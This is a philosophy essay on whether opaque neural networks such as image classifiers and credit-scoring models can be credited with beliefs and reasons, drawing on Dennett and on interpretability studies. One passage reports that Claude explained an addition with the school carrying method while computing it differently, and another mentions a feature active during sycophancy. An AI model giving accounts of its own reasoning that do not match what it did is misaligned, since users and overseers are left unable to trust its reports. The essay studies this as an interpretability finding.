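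The function f is an invented example, but a working system can belong in the same cell. Computers use short formulas to produce random-looking numbers. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. The formula is easy to apply by hand, but attributing beliefs or desires to it would not help anyone guess the next number.

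A proper black box must be both complex and impossible to describe in terms of beliefs or reasons. Only experiments can show whether real image classifiers meet both conditions. In the meantime, networks that do arithmetic are a useful test case, because researchers have worked out in some detail how they reach their answers.

### Networks that add

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had trained it to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. They had not given the network a method for doing this, and the one it learned was not obvious from its weights.

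The method turned out to resemble adding hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock face, 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Measured clockwise from 12, the number 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network works with the sines and cosines of such angles, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

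cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, so its angle is 60 degrees. To choose an answer, the network in effect scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the clock, 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

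With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using several circles. On one of them, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart, so the neighbouring answer is about 45 degrees away and scores 0.71. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on that circle, because 8 times 14 is 112, almost one full turn. But on another circle, where consecutive numbers are 35 places apart, the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from its circles, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the frequencies in this account damaged the network's answers, and removing the others did not.

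One of the network's features is therefore close to cos(2π × 14a/113), where a is one of the numbers to be added. On its own, this looks no more meaningful than f. The nearest everyday description is that it shows roughly where a falls in a repeating cycle of eight, and even that is slightly off, because the cycle is about 8.07 long. Nobody would cite it as a reason for thinking that the answer is 37. But it makes sense to someone who knows its role in the larger calculation. The same could be true of f, because Günther and Kasirzadeh don't describe a larger calculation in which f is used.

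An observer can predict the adding network's outputs almost perfectly by treating it as believing that 100 plus 50 makes 37 and wanting to give the right answer. An observer who knows only that engineers trained it to add modulo 113 can do the same, so the belief adds no predictive power, as with the alarm clock. The belief also doesn't explain the circles. The network can be described as having beliefs if reliable prediction is enough, but not if the beliefs must add predictive power or explain the steps between input and output.

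"Uninterpretable" and "not mentalistically interpretable" are different claims. A model is uninterpretable if people can find no account of what its features do, and not mentalistically interpretable if no such account can take the form of beliefs and reasons. Zednik notes that people can explain a computing system physically, mathematically or by reasons, and regards all three as legitimate. Nanda and colleagues explained a network's workings mathematically, after which it was no longer a black box, but they did not find beliefs behind the individual steps. Günther and Kasirzadeh tend to conflate the two claims when they infer from people's inability to grasp what a feature represents that no explanation by beliefs exists. Researchers could one day learn what the feature represents and still find no explanation by beliefs.

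Large language models also seem to use circles for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Some of these circles are much easier to describe in words than those in the small network. Two numbers share a point on the circle of 10 exactly when they have the same last digit, and on the circle of 2 when both are odd or both are even. The ordinary proposition "the number ends in 5" therefore describes a position on the circle of 10. So a mathematical mechanism can have everyday content when everyday language has a word for what the mechanism represents.

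Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the rough estimate is in the low nineties, 95 is the only nearby number that fits. The researchers traced these pathways in a more readable substitute network that imitates the original, so their account is approximate, but they also tested parts of it by altering the original model's activity.

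When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding up the tens. A person would be expected to explain the sum this way, but the explanation does not match what the model computed. It would also be a poor guide to the model's mistakes, because a fault in the rough estimate could produce 85 or 105 with the last digit still correct, and the school method gives no reason to expect that. The mechanism is easier to state in terms of beliefs than the sines and cosines of the small network, since a person might think "the sum is about 92" or "the sum ends in 5". But the researchers had to look inside the model to find those propositions, because Claude had mentioned neither the estimate nor the separate calculation of the last digit.

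## Whether beliefs need matching parts inside the system

Premise 4 of Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is that if people cannot describe the content of a network's decisive features in mentalistic terms, no attribution of beliefs to the network as a whole predicts what it does. This would follow if a system could believe something only by having a part that represents it. Some philosophers think that is so, but Dennett, whose test of belief Günther and Kasirzadeh use, does not.

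### Attributing beliefs before looking for them

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that an observer first discovers that the intentional stance works on some object, and only then tries to interpret some of its internal states as representations. An internal state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that already qualifies as a believer. On this view, someone who cannot say what f represents doesn't yet know how the dog classifier carries any beliefs it has, but that ignorance is no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

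Dennett's best-known example comes from his 1970s essay *A Cure for the Common Code?*, in which the designer of a chess program complains that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, who can expect the queen to appear and prepare to chase it with lesser pieces. But an engineer who searched the rival program's code would find nothing that means "get the queen out early", because the tendency results from other rules working together.

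Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, recounts a similar case with two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely model Mary's. The other, Sally, runs a very different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from small differences in timing and error. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well. Stich, a critic of Dennett, takes this to show that, on Dennett's account, attributing beliefs to a system commits us only to its having some mechanism that produces the right sort of behaviour.

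*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that beliefs can predict a system's behaviour well without corresponding to anything inside it. Fodor held that the pattern people see in behaviour must also exist in the brain, and more cleanly there. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly result that none of them contains. For example, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics because natural selection favoured wings that did, although no wing contains a statement of those principles. Training might similarly make a network's outputs fit a rule such as "answer 'dog' when there is a dog" without the network containing a statement of that rule, since training keeps changing the weights until the outputs fit.

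### A parole board's beliefs

Zerilli applies Dennett's approach to neural networks by attributing to them whatever beliefs and desires would make sense for a person doing the same task. His main example is a network that estimates whether prisoners seeking parole will reoffend. It takes in 80 facts about each prisoner, such as past offences and age at first arrest, and passes them through hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Zerilli treats the 80 facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training as its standing beliefs about reoffending.

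To show how prediction would work, he makes up three such generalisations. The first rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence is above grade 8 in seriousness and they are over 21. The second rates them as high-risk if their record contains more than a certain number of episodes, and the third rates them as low-risk if they have behaved well. Each rule gives the opposite rating when its condition is not met. An observer who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a grade 7 offence will be rated low-risk.

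That prediction is easy because all three rules agree. They disagree about a 40-year-old who committed a grade 9 offence and has behaved well since. The first rule rates this person as high-risk and the third as low-risk. The observer then needs to know how the network weighs the considerations against each other, and can't learn this by asking what a parole officer would believe. Zerilli accepts that a belief which explains one decision may not hold in general, and may even contradict the network's other beliefs.

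He also cites Dressel and Farid (2018) as evidence that a few beliefs can predict much of a system's behaviour. He says they found that the ratings of a risk assessment tool with 137 variables could be predicted from only two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions. But Dressel and Farid compared how accurately the tool and a two-variable formula predicted reoffending, and found that each was right about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't show that the tool's ratings can be predicted from the two variables, because two methods that are each right about 65 per cent of offenders could still disagree about as many as 70 per cent of them.

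Zerilli's rule is best read as a source of hypotheses. The observer can use it to choose which beliefs to try first, but can find out whether they fit only by comparing them with the network's outputs. This casts doubt on premise 4, because the observer can propose and test these beliefs without interpreting any hidden units.

### A network with no separate beliefs

The main argument on the other side comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990). In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then beliefs do not exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether memory does work this way.

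Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on their claim that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states with content, each of which can cause other beliefs and actions. For example, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Two beliefs or desires can also favour the same action while only one of them produces it. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at the office. On this view, it is possible that she went there only because she wanted to see her assistant, even if she would have gone for the e-mail had the assistant been away.

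Many older models of memory store each proposition at its own point in a diagram of linked concepts, so a psychologist can delete one without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues contrasted these models with a small network they had trained to judge 16 statements about animals, such as "dogs have fur". It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, and was trained to give an output near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no weight or group of weights in the second amounted to the belief that fish have eggs.

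A network of this shape has only 68 weights, and they store all the statements jointly. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored statement produced a given answer. If people's memories were like this, it would make no sense to ask which desire led Alice to go to the office either. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Ramsey and colleagues contrast caloric with the planets, which existed even though astronomers before Copernicus badly misdescribed them. They admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, so whether beliefs are more like caloric or the planets is a matter of judgement.

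One reply is that folk psychology never made any claim about how memory is arranged. Egan argues this in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointing out that tables and chairs don't stop existing because a scientific theory has no place for middle-sized objects. Another reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues objected that such patterns are brief, whereas people go on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else.

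The most damaging reply to their argument is that memories can share all their weights and still have separate effects. For example, a network might multiply two inputs by the weights 2 and 1 and add the results. It gives 2 + 1 = 3 for the inputs 1 and 1, and 2 − 1 = 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. If these are two facts it has learned, each fact depends on both weights. But changing both weights to 1.5 erases the second fact, since the answer for 1 and −1 becomes 0, and preserves the first, since the answer for 1 and 1 is still 3.

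The removed part of the weights was 0.5 and −0.5. For the inputs 1 and 1, that part had contributed 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the second memory was present but had no effect, like Alice's wish to send e-mail. The two memories separate perfectly only because their sets of inputs are at right angles. In larger networks with non-linear units, memories usually interfere to some extent. Still, storage in shared weights doesn't by itself rule out separate causes. Forster and Saidel made the same point against Ramsey and colleagues in 1994 with a network of their own.

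If belief did require separate inner parts, Günther and Kasirzadeh could defend premise 4. But nobody has found separate beliefs in the brain, and if the brain turned out to store them jointly, people would fail the test along with the dog classifier. The argument would then no longer distinguish a proper black box from the judge or loan officer it replaces.

### Deep and shallow concepts

How much the inside of a system matters may depend on the mental state in question. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" concepts in folk psychology, which apply only to states produced in a certain way, from "shallow" ones, which apply largely regardless of mechanism. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well at tasks for which others use it, such as working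 out how an object would look if rotated. Psychologists conclude that these people do the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it.

Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are shallow. He objects to the argument that a complete description of a language model's calculations leaves no room for beliefs, saying that one system can have several correct descriptions at different levels, as people presumably do. If he is right about belief, an uninterpretable feature such as f does not rule it out. Ramsey and colleagues in effect treat belief as deep, because they think its everyday meaning includes an assumption about how memory is organised.

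The case of Alice suggests a compromise that neither side proposes. The concept of believing could be shallow while the concept of acting for a particular reason is deeper. Alice's behaviour may be enough to show that she wants to send e-mail and wants to see her assistant. It isn't enough to show which desire was her reason for going, and asking what she would have done without one of them doesn't help, because she would have gone anyway. Similarly, a dog classifier might answer "dog" to a picture showing both the ears and the muzzle, and give the same answer with either one covered. An engineer would have to look inside the classifier to tell which one it used. Premise 4 is weak as a claim about beliefs, but a version of it about reasons would be harder to dismiss.

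### How much the belief in dogs predicts

*Real Patterns* gives a way to measure whether an attribution predicts anything. Dennett printed pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, alternating between ten black and ten white, and had a computer disturb some of the dots at random. Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions usually takes fewer bits. A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if some such description is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found it. More noise adds more exceptions, until the description is no shorter than the full list.

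The same test works on a dog classifier's answers. Suppose it judges 1,000 pictures, half of them with dogs, and is right about 95 per cent. Someone wants to send the 1,000 answers to a friend who has the same pictures. Without any rule this takes about 1,000 bits, one for each answer. With the rule "it says 'dog' when it sees a dog", the friend can work out most of the answers and needs to know only where the 50 exceptions are. If exceptions occur with probability p, the average cost per picture is

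H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this is 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits. The answers now take about 286 bits, which saves 714. The rule has to be sent once, but it is short. The friend also has to be able to recognise dogs, which most people can already do.

The classifier's answers follow a real pattern, which anybody can describe by saying that the network believes there is a dog in the picture and wants to say so. This description doesn't mention f, so premise 4, as a claim about all belief attributions, is false of this network, however opaque its features are. A proper black box works as intended by definition, so its answers will always follow a pattern of this kind if people can do the task themselves.

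Many tasks differ from the dog case. A bank's model may answer "default" for most of the applicants who will default, but an observer can't use this to predict its answers, because nobody knows yet who will default. The observer would need to know what the model bases its answers on, such as income or earlier debts. Opaque features are a much greater obstacle here, and this case is closer to what Günther and Kasirzadeh are worried about.

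An engineer with all the weights could predict every answer the dog classifier gives. But if the classifier has a million weights of 16 bits each, sending them takes 16 million bits. At a saving of 0.286 bits per picture, it would take about 56 million pictures to save that many bits. Dennett imagines two gamblers who make a similar choice. One bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other bets on a more complicated pattern that gives fewer errors but takes more work for each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

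The belief that there is a dog in the picture is a poor explanation, however, because it only repeats the answer. A refused applicant would learn just as little from hearing that the model believed they would default. What people want to know is why the model believed it, and the coding test can be extended to beliefs that might serve as reasons. Suppose that 100 of the pictures show dogs whose ears are hidden, and that 40 of the 50 errors occur among these. The friend can then expect errors at a rate of 40 per cent in those pictures and about 1 per cent in the other 900, and the cost is

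100 × H(0.4) + 900 × H(0.011) ≈ 97 + 79 = 176 bits

Saying that the network believes dogs have visible ears would save another 110 bits. If every such attempt failed, and the errors looked random whichever familiar parts or colours the observer considered, the observer could predict the network's answer but not the reason for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh seem to have something close to this in mind, and it is a more defensible claim than premise 4.

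### Too simple to believe anything

The saving of 714 bits satisfies only the first of Dennett's conditions, that the intentional stance predict reliably. The classifier does badly on the second, that the intentional stance add something to what the other stances predict. "It is a dog detector" is a description from the design stance, about what engineers trained the network to do, and it predicts the same 950 answers. Saying that the network believes there is a dog and wants to report it saves no more bits. The belief about ears adds nothing either, because "it is a dog detector that relies on ears" predicts the answers just as well.

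Attributing desires, in particular, doesn't help with prediction in this case. Zerilli concedes that the goals of networks like these are trivial. A human parole officer's desires matter for prediction because a corrupt officer might release a dangerous prisoner in return for a favour. A network that rates prisoners has no such ulterior motives, so anyone who knows what it has learned can take its goal for granted.

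This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's opacity. If engineers replaced f with features that plainly stand for ears, muzzles and fur, we could still predict its answers as well by calling it a "dog detector" as by attributing beliefs to it. Both the transparent and the opaque classifier would fail Dennett's second condition because their behaviour is too simple. So even if Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that the intentional stance doesn't apply to the dog classifier, its strange features may not be the reason.

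Bennett (1993), a philosopher who mostly sides with Dennett, holds in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so a belief about food has nothing left to explain. Other animals look for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. All these episodes have in common is that the animal does something likely to get it food. A physiologist could explain each one separately without noticing that they belong together.

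The dog classifier meets this demand for its inputs but not for its responses. Its inputs vary, since pictures of dogs can differ in almost every pixel, and for anyone who doesn't know the formula, "there is a dog" is the best way to say what they have in common. But the classifier always responds in the same way, with a label. And if it answers "dog" whenever f is above 1, someone who knows the formula can describe it in the same way as the sea creature, as one stimulus followed by one response.

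In *True Believers*, Dennett uses a thermostat to show what would have to change before it made sense to say that a simple device has beliefs. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well as the heat of a room, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. Suppose that engineers let it see people shivering, tell it where it is, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more they add, the less suitable it becomes for any other job, and the more natural it is to say that it believes the room is cold.

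Similarly, a dog classifier built into a household robot might lead the robot to fill a bowl, shut a gate, walk around a sleeping animal or call the owner, depending on the circumstances. We could then connect these actions by saying that the robot believes the dog is here, whereas no simple description of a detector would cover them. Yet the classifier's network could be the same as before, with features as hard to interpret as f.

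### Two formal tests

Computer scientists have turned this question into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device is described by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues. Their test uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)D)

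Here p is the observer's prior probability that the system is an agent, A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible agents, and D is the same average over possible devices.

For the dog classifier, the best device is a dog detector with a 5 per cent error rate, and the best agent is one that wants to label dogs correctly and makes mistakes equally often. Both give the 1,000 answers the same probability. If A and D are equal, they cancel out, and an observer who began at 50 per cent stays there. If specifying the agent takes 10 more bits than specifying the device, because the description must include a goal as well as how the system sees the pictures, then A is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller than D, and the probability that the classifier is an agent falls to about 0.1 per cent.

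Suppose an object moves around a small grid, like those on which Orseau and colleagues tried out their method, and always reaches the same square even though somebody rearranges the walls 20 times. The observed route might have a probability of one half each time if the object is an agent that wants to reach the square, but only one eighth under the best description of it as a device. The evidence then favours the agent by 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. Because the routes have nothing in common except where they end, this calculation expresses Bennett's demand in numerical form.

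MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a different measure. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, compared with treating every option as equally likely. For a single choice between n options, the measure is

average of log₂ P(choice | goal) − log₂ (1/n)

where P comes from an imperfect pursuer of the goal whose reliability best fits the system. For the dog classifier, with correct labels as the goal and two options, this gives −0.286 + 1 = 0.714 bits per picture. Over 1,000 pictures it comes to 714 bits, exactly the saving from the shorter code.

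The two tests give different results for the classifier because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a rival description of the system as a device. These comparisons correspond to Dennett's first and second conditions, respectively. Both tests use only behaviour, so neither requires knowing what f represents.

### Unfamiliar pictures

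Agreement on 1,000 pictures shows only how the classifier behaves on pictures like those. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and lose their meaning when people apply them in all circumstances. In later notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1990), he compared a believer to a flip-flop, an electronic part that stores one bit. The manufacturer specifies what the part does if the voltages are steady and the signals arrive in the right order. Outside those conditions, its behavior can be predicted only from physics.

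Suppose that the pixel x₂ in the camera fails and always reads 0.02, which is nearly black. The four values in picture B earlier gave an f of 0.011, far below the threshold of 1. With x₂ at 0.02 and the others unchanged,

f = 0.5⁷ × (1/0.02³) × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 293

and the network answers "dog". With x₄ and x₅ as they are, it would do the same for any picture in which x₁ was above about 0.22, whatever the picture showed. Nothing in the 1,000 test pictures would have warned an observer, since the camera was working when somebody took them. The attribution of a belief about dogs and the description of the network as a dog detector both give the wrong prediction here. The formula gives the right one.

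The intentional stance can still work in unfamiliar situations. Most positions in the middle of a chess game have never occurred before, yet an opponent can expect a good program to protect its queen. The stance works there because the new positions obey the same rules and the program's methods still apply. An observer who has seen only the program's past games can't be sure the methods will still apply, but an engineer who knows them has some grounds for thinking so. Matching inner parts may therefore be unnecessary for having a belief but still useful for deciding how far to rely on attributing it. For the dog classifier, that means finding out what features like f respond to before a camera fails.

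## What a feature inside a network could be about

Premise 3 of Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is that nobody can put the content of features like f in mentalistic terms. The odd formula for f seems to support this, but some equally odd formulas have a familiar meaning. Canada's weather service calculates wind chill from the air temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and the wind speed v, in kilometres per hour:

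13.12 + 0.6215T − 11.37v⁰·¹⁶ + 0.3965Tv⁰·¹⁶

At −10 degrees with a wind of 30 kilometres per hour, the wind chill formula gives about −20. People in Winnipeg know that this number is about how cold the air feels on bare skin, but nobody could guess that from the formula's exponent of 0.16. A newcomer would have to notice when the number goes up and down, or see what people do when they hear it. The same two kinds of evidence are relevant to what the feature f is about, and the formula for f doesn't provide either.

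### Information and use

Philosophers have many theories of what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two principles behind most of them. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Some neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are in view, and did so in the environment where the animal's ancestors evolved. On the use principle, a state represents the target of the behaviour it drives. If amplifying a unit makes a system seek out cats, that is some evidence the unit represents cats. Few philosophers think either principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often doesn't settle which of several things a state represents.

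Suppose a dog classifier is trained on 1,000 pictures, half of them with dogs, and one of its hidden units has a high output on 450 of the dog pictures and 50 of the others. Someone who saw only that the output was high for one of these pictures could guess that it showed a dog and be right nine times out of ten.

A high output would be poor evidence of a dog among the photographs on somebody's phone. If 100 out of 10,000 photographs showed a dog, the unit's output would be high for 90 of those and 990 of the rest, so a high output would mean a dog only about 8 per cent of the time. An information theory therefore has to specify which conditions count. Some theories choose the conditions in which the state developed, which for a network would be its training pictures.

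This choice still doesn't settle what the unit represents, because several descriptions fit the training pictures. Suppose that they divide up as follows.

| Training pictures | Number | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with visible fur | 450 | high |
| Dog indoors with no visible fur | 50 | low |
| Fur but no dog, such as a cat or a rug | 25 | high |
| Park with no dog and no fur | 25 | high |
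| None of these | 450 | low |

If the unit represents dogs, its output is right for 900 of the 1,000 pictures. If it represents fur texture, its output is right for 975, and if it represents "a dog or a park", it is right for 925. All three scores would look respectable in a research report, but the description "fur or a park" fits all 1,000 pictures.

However, the best correlation can't determine what a feature is about. The condition that correlates best with a high output is always whatever makes the output high, which for f is its formula. A feature with that content could never be wrong, but beliefs about dogs can be, as when someone takes a wolf for a dog. Chalmers notes that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires a representation to be capable of misrepresenting. If the unit represents dogs, its output is a mistake for 100 of the pictures, but the correlation alone gives no reason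 to call any output a mistake.

The use principle seems to favour "dog", since raising the unit's output raises the network's dog score. The same would be true of a unit that responded to leads, lawns or tennis balls. A network that only detects dogs can use a feature only as evidence for or against a dog, so on this principle every helpful feature would be about dogs. If the network also had to recognise cats and bears, and raising the unit's output raised all three scores, "fur" would be the better interpretation. The dog classifier is therefore a poor place to look for definite content, because it uses its features for only one task.

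### What interventions can settle

Researchers can rule out some candidates for what a feature is about by editing pictures so that things that usually occur together appear separately. The expected pattern of outputs is different for each candidate.

| Edited picture | "Dog" | "Fur" | "Dog or park" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors, with smooth skin instead of fur | high | low | high |
| Teapot indoors, covered in fur | low | high | low |
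| Park with the dog removed | low | low | high |

Suppose the results are low, high and high. None of the three candidates predicts this, but "fur or a park" does. Arbitrary pairs like that make people doubt whether a feature has any content. But lawns and furry coats both consist of short, fine, roughly parallel lines. An engineer who noticed this might try a picture of a broom. If the output was high again, "short fine lines" would be a better description than "fur or a park". It is also an ordinary description, so the unit would have seemed strange only because people first described it in the wrong words.

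Premise 3 has to rule out discoveries of this kind, and nobody can do that by reading a formula. Such discoveries aren't guaranteed either, since someone might try a hundred edited pictures and find that each new description needed another exception.

Researchers can also test how a network uses a feature by altering the network's internal activity. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads another network's internal activity, to tell whether there was a black tile on square e4. The probe's success showed that the activity correlated with the tile, but such correlations are easy to find, and the network might not have used this one. The researchers then altered the activity to correspond to a white tile on e4, and the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there.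 The correlation and the network's use of the activity both supported the interpretation that the activity represented which tile was on e4. Together they are much better evidence of content than either would be alone.

No number of experiments can rule out every alternative account of what a feature is about. The philosopher Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since one is never present without the other. Quine called this problem the inscrutability of reference, and Demichelis (2026) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that the problem applies to machines too. For example, nobody can edit a picture so that it contains a dog but no dog parts. But this only weakly supports the no-content reading, on which no belief fits a proper black box, because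 Quine's puzzle was about human speakers, and most people would rather leave it unsolved than conclude that human words don't refer to anything.

### Lucie's credit score

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) locates content entirely outside the network. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Lucie's bank refuses her a mortgage because SmartCredit, a neural network with ten layers of 128 units, has given her a credit score of 550. When Lucie asks to see how it did this, the bank shows her a list of about 100,000 numbers that describe her and lets her watch the calculation. She points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness.

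The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her. Lucie then asks whether it was her income, her late credit card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these facts enters the network, but it can't tell her how the network weighs them.

Cappelen and Dever think that looking inside the network is the wrong way to find its content. Looking inside works for a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number from 2 upwards, because the steps show why the output is about primes. When the steps are as obscure as SmartCredit's, some people conclude that there is no content. Others suppose that the content is too alien for any human to express, or hope that better tools will extract something comprehensible. These reactions correspond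 closely to the no-content, no-access and present-tools readings of "proper". Cappelen and Dever reject all three because, they argue, content depends on a system's history and surroundings. Similarly, a banknote's value depends on how people treat it, so examining its threads or molecules would not explain why it is valuable.

*Making AI Intelligible* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and later a stranger can use it to refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist. The stranger refers to Feynman because a chain of speakers leads back to him, and nothing in the stranger's head would reveal whom the name refers to. In the book's example, a neural network called SmartCredit, training takes the place of the naming. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusts the weights until the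 outputs match the labels. On this account, that history connects the output to the property of being high risk.

Cappelen and Dever show that an output's meaning depends on how the labels determine it. In their example, a programmer called Pat mistakenly labels three good borrowers "high risk". If the output means whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it means "high risk, or one of these three people", but if it means what Pat intended the label to indicate, it means "high risk". The second rule would also give the dog classifier's final answer a definite content, because the people who labelled its pictures were thinking of dogs, not of "dogs or parks".

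If this theory is right, an obscure calculation is no evidence that a network's output lacks content. But premise 3 is about hidden features such as f, which nobody labelled. Training shaped the hidden units too, and kept whatever helped to find dogs. It would have kept a fur detector or a lawn detector for the same reason, so appealing to training doesn't rule out any of the earlier candidates. Cappelen and Dever concentrate on explicit outputs and leave the content of internal states for later work.

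A more serious worry is that this kind of content may be real and still be useless for explaining a decision. Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that detects stop signs. They write that it presumably responds causally to a hugely complicated structural property of photographs, which they call S and which probably no human mind could grasp. S and stop signs go together in ordinary photographs, but a few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can produce a photograph of a stop sign without S. The network then fails to detect the sign because S is missing. On their theory its output may still be about stop signs, but that doesn't help explain why it missed this one.

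Suppose that engineers train one network on mortgage defaults and another on bankruptcies, and that by coincidence the two end up with identical weights. Their outputs have different contents because their training histories differ, but both networks give Lucie 550 by the same steps. The difference in content doesn't affect the calculation, so it can't explain why the result was 550 and not 700.

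The banknote's value also lies outside the paper, yet it explains why a shopkeeper hands over a loaf of bread, because the shopkeeper recognises the note as money and acts on that. No unit in SmartCredit recognises how the network was trained. The content of the score can explain why the bank relies on it, since the bank knows what the network was trained to do, but that doesn't answer Lucie's question about her application.

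Cappelen and Dever admit that their theory leaves Lucie far short of a justification. They add that people justify their decisions without knowing anything about their own neurons, so knowing a network's calculations must be unnecessary too. That is true of people, who can answer questions and whose answers we can compare with the rest of what they say and do, but SmartCredit only outputs a number between 1 and 1,000.

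### Content without a sentence

A hidden feature may have content that cannot serve as a reason. As Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" showed, knowing which concepts a system uses is not enough to identify its reasons. The picture edits above could at most show that a unit stands for fur. The concept alone is not a reason, though the proposition "there is fur in this picture" might be one if the network treats it as true and answers "dog" because of it. The Othello result goes further because "there is a black tile on e4" is a proposition, and changing the corresponding activity changed the network's moves.

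Some features we can name may not be concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a language model that was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect how the model behaves rather than anything it represents. An English label for a feature is therefore not enough to refute premise 3.

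Chalmers also distinguishes mentalistic interpretability, which tries to find out whether a system has genuine mental states, from a non-mentalistic kind that looks for goals and models of the world without assuming a mind. Premise 3 uses "mentalistic" more broadly, for any explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore need to show only that nothing in the dog classifier works even roughly like a judgement that there is fur in the picture, not that the classifier lacks a mind.

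The wider class of generalized attitudes, which includes the thermostat's, makes it harder for an algorithm to count as a proper black box. Chalmers includes the map-like representations a mouse uses to find its way around. A map isn't built like a sentence, but it can still be accurate or inaccurate. He also allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and suggests that researchers might invent notation to capture them, even if only imperfectly.

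There might be a definite set of scenes in which a high value of f would be correct, even though no phrase in any human language describes that set. The formula for f wouldn't describe it either, because it gives the conditions under which f is high, not those under which a high value would be a mistake. This possibility is the best case for the no-access reading, on which a model may have reasons that people cannot know.

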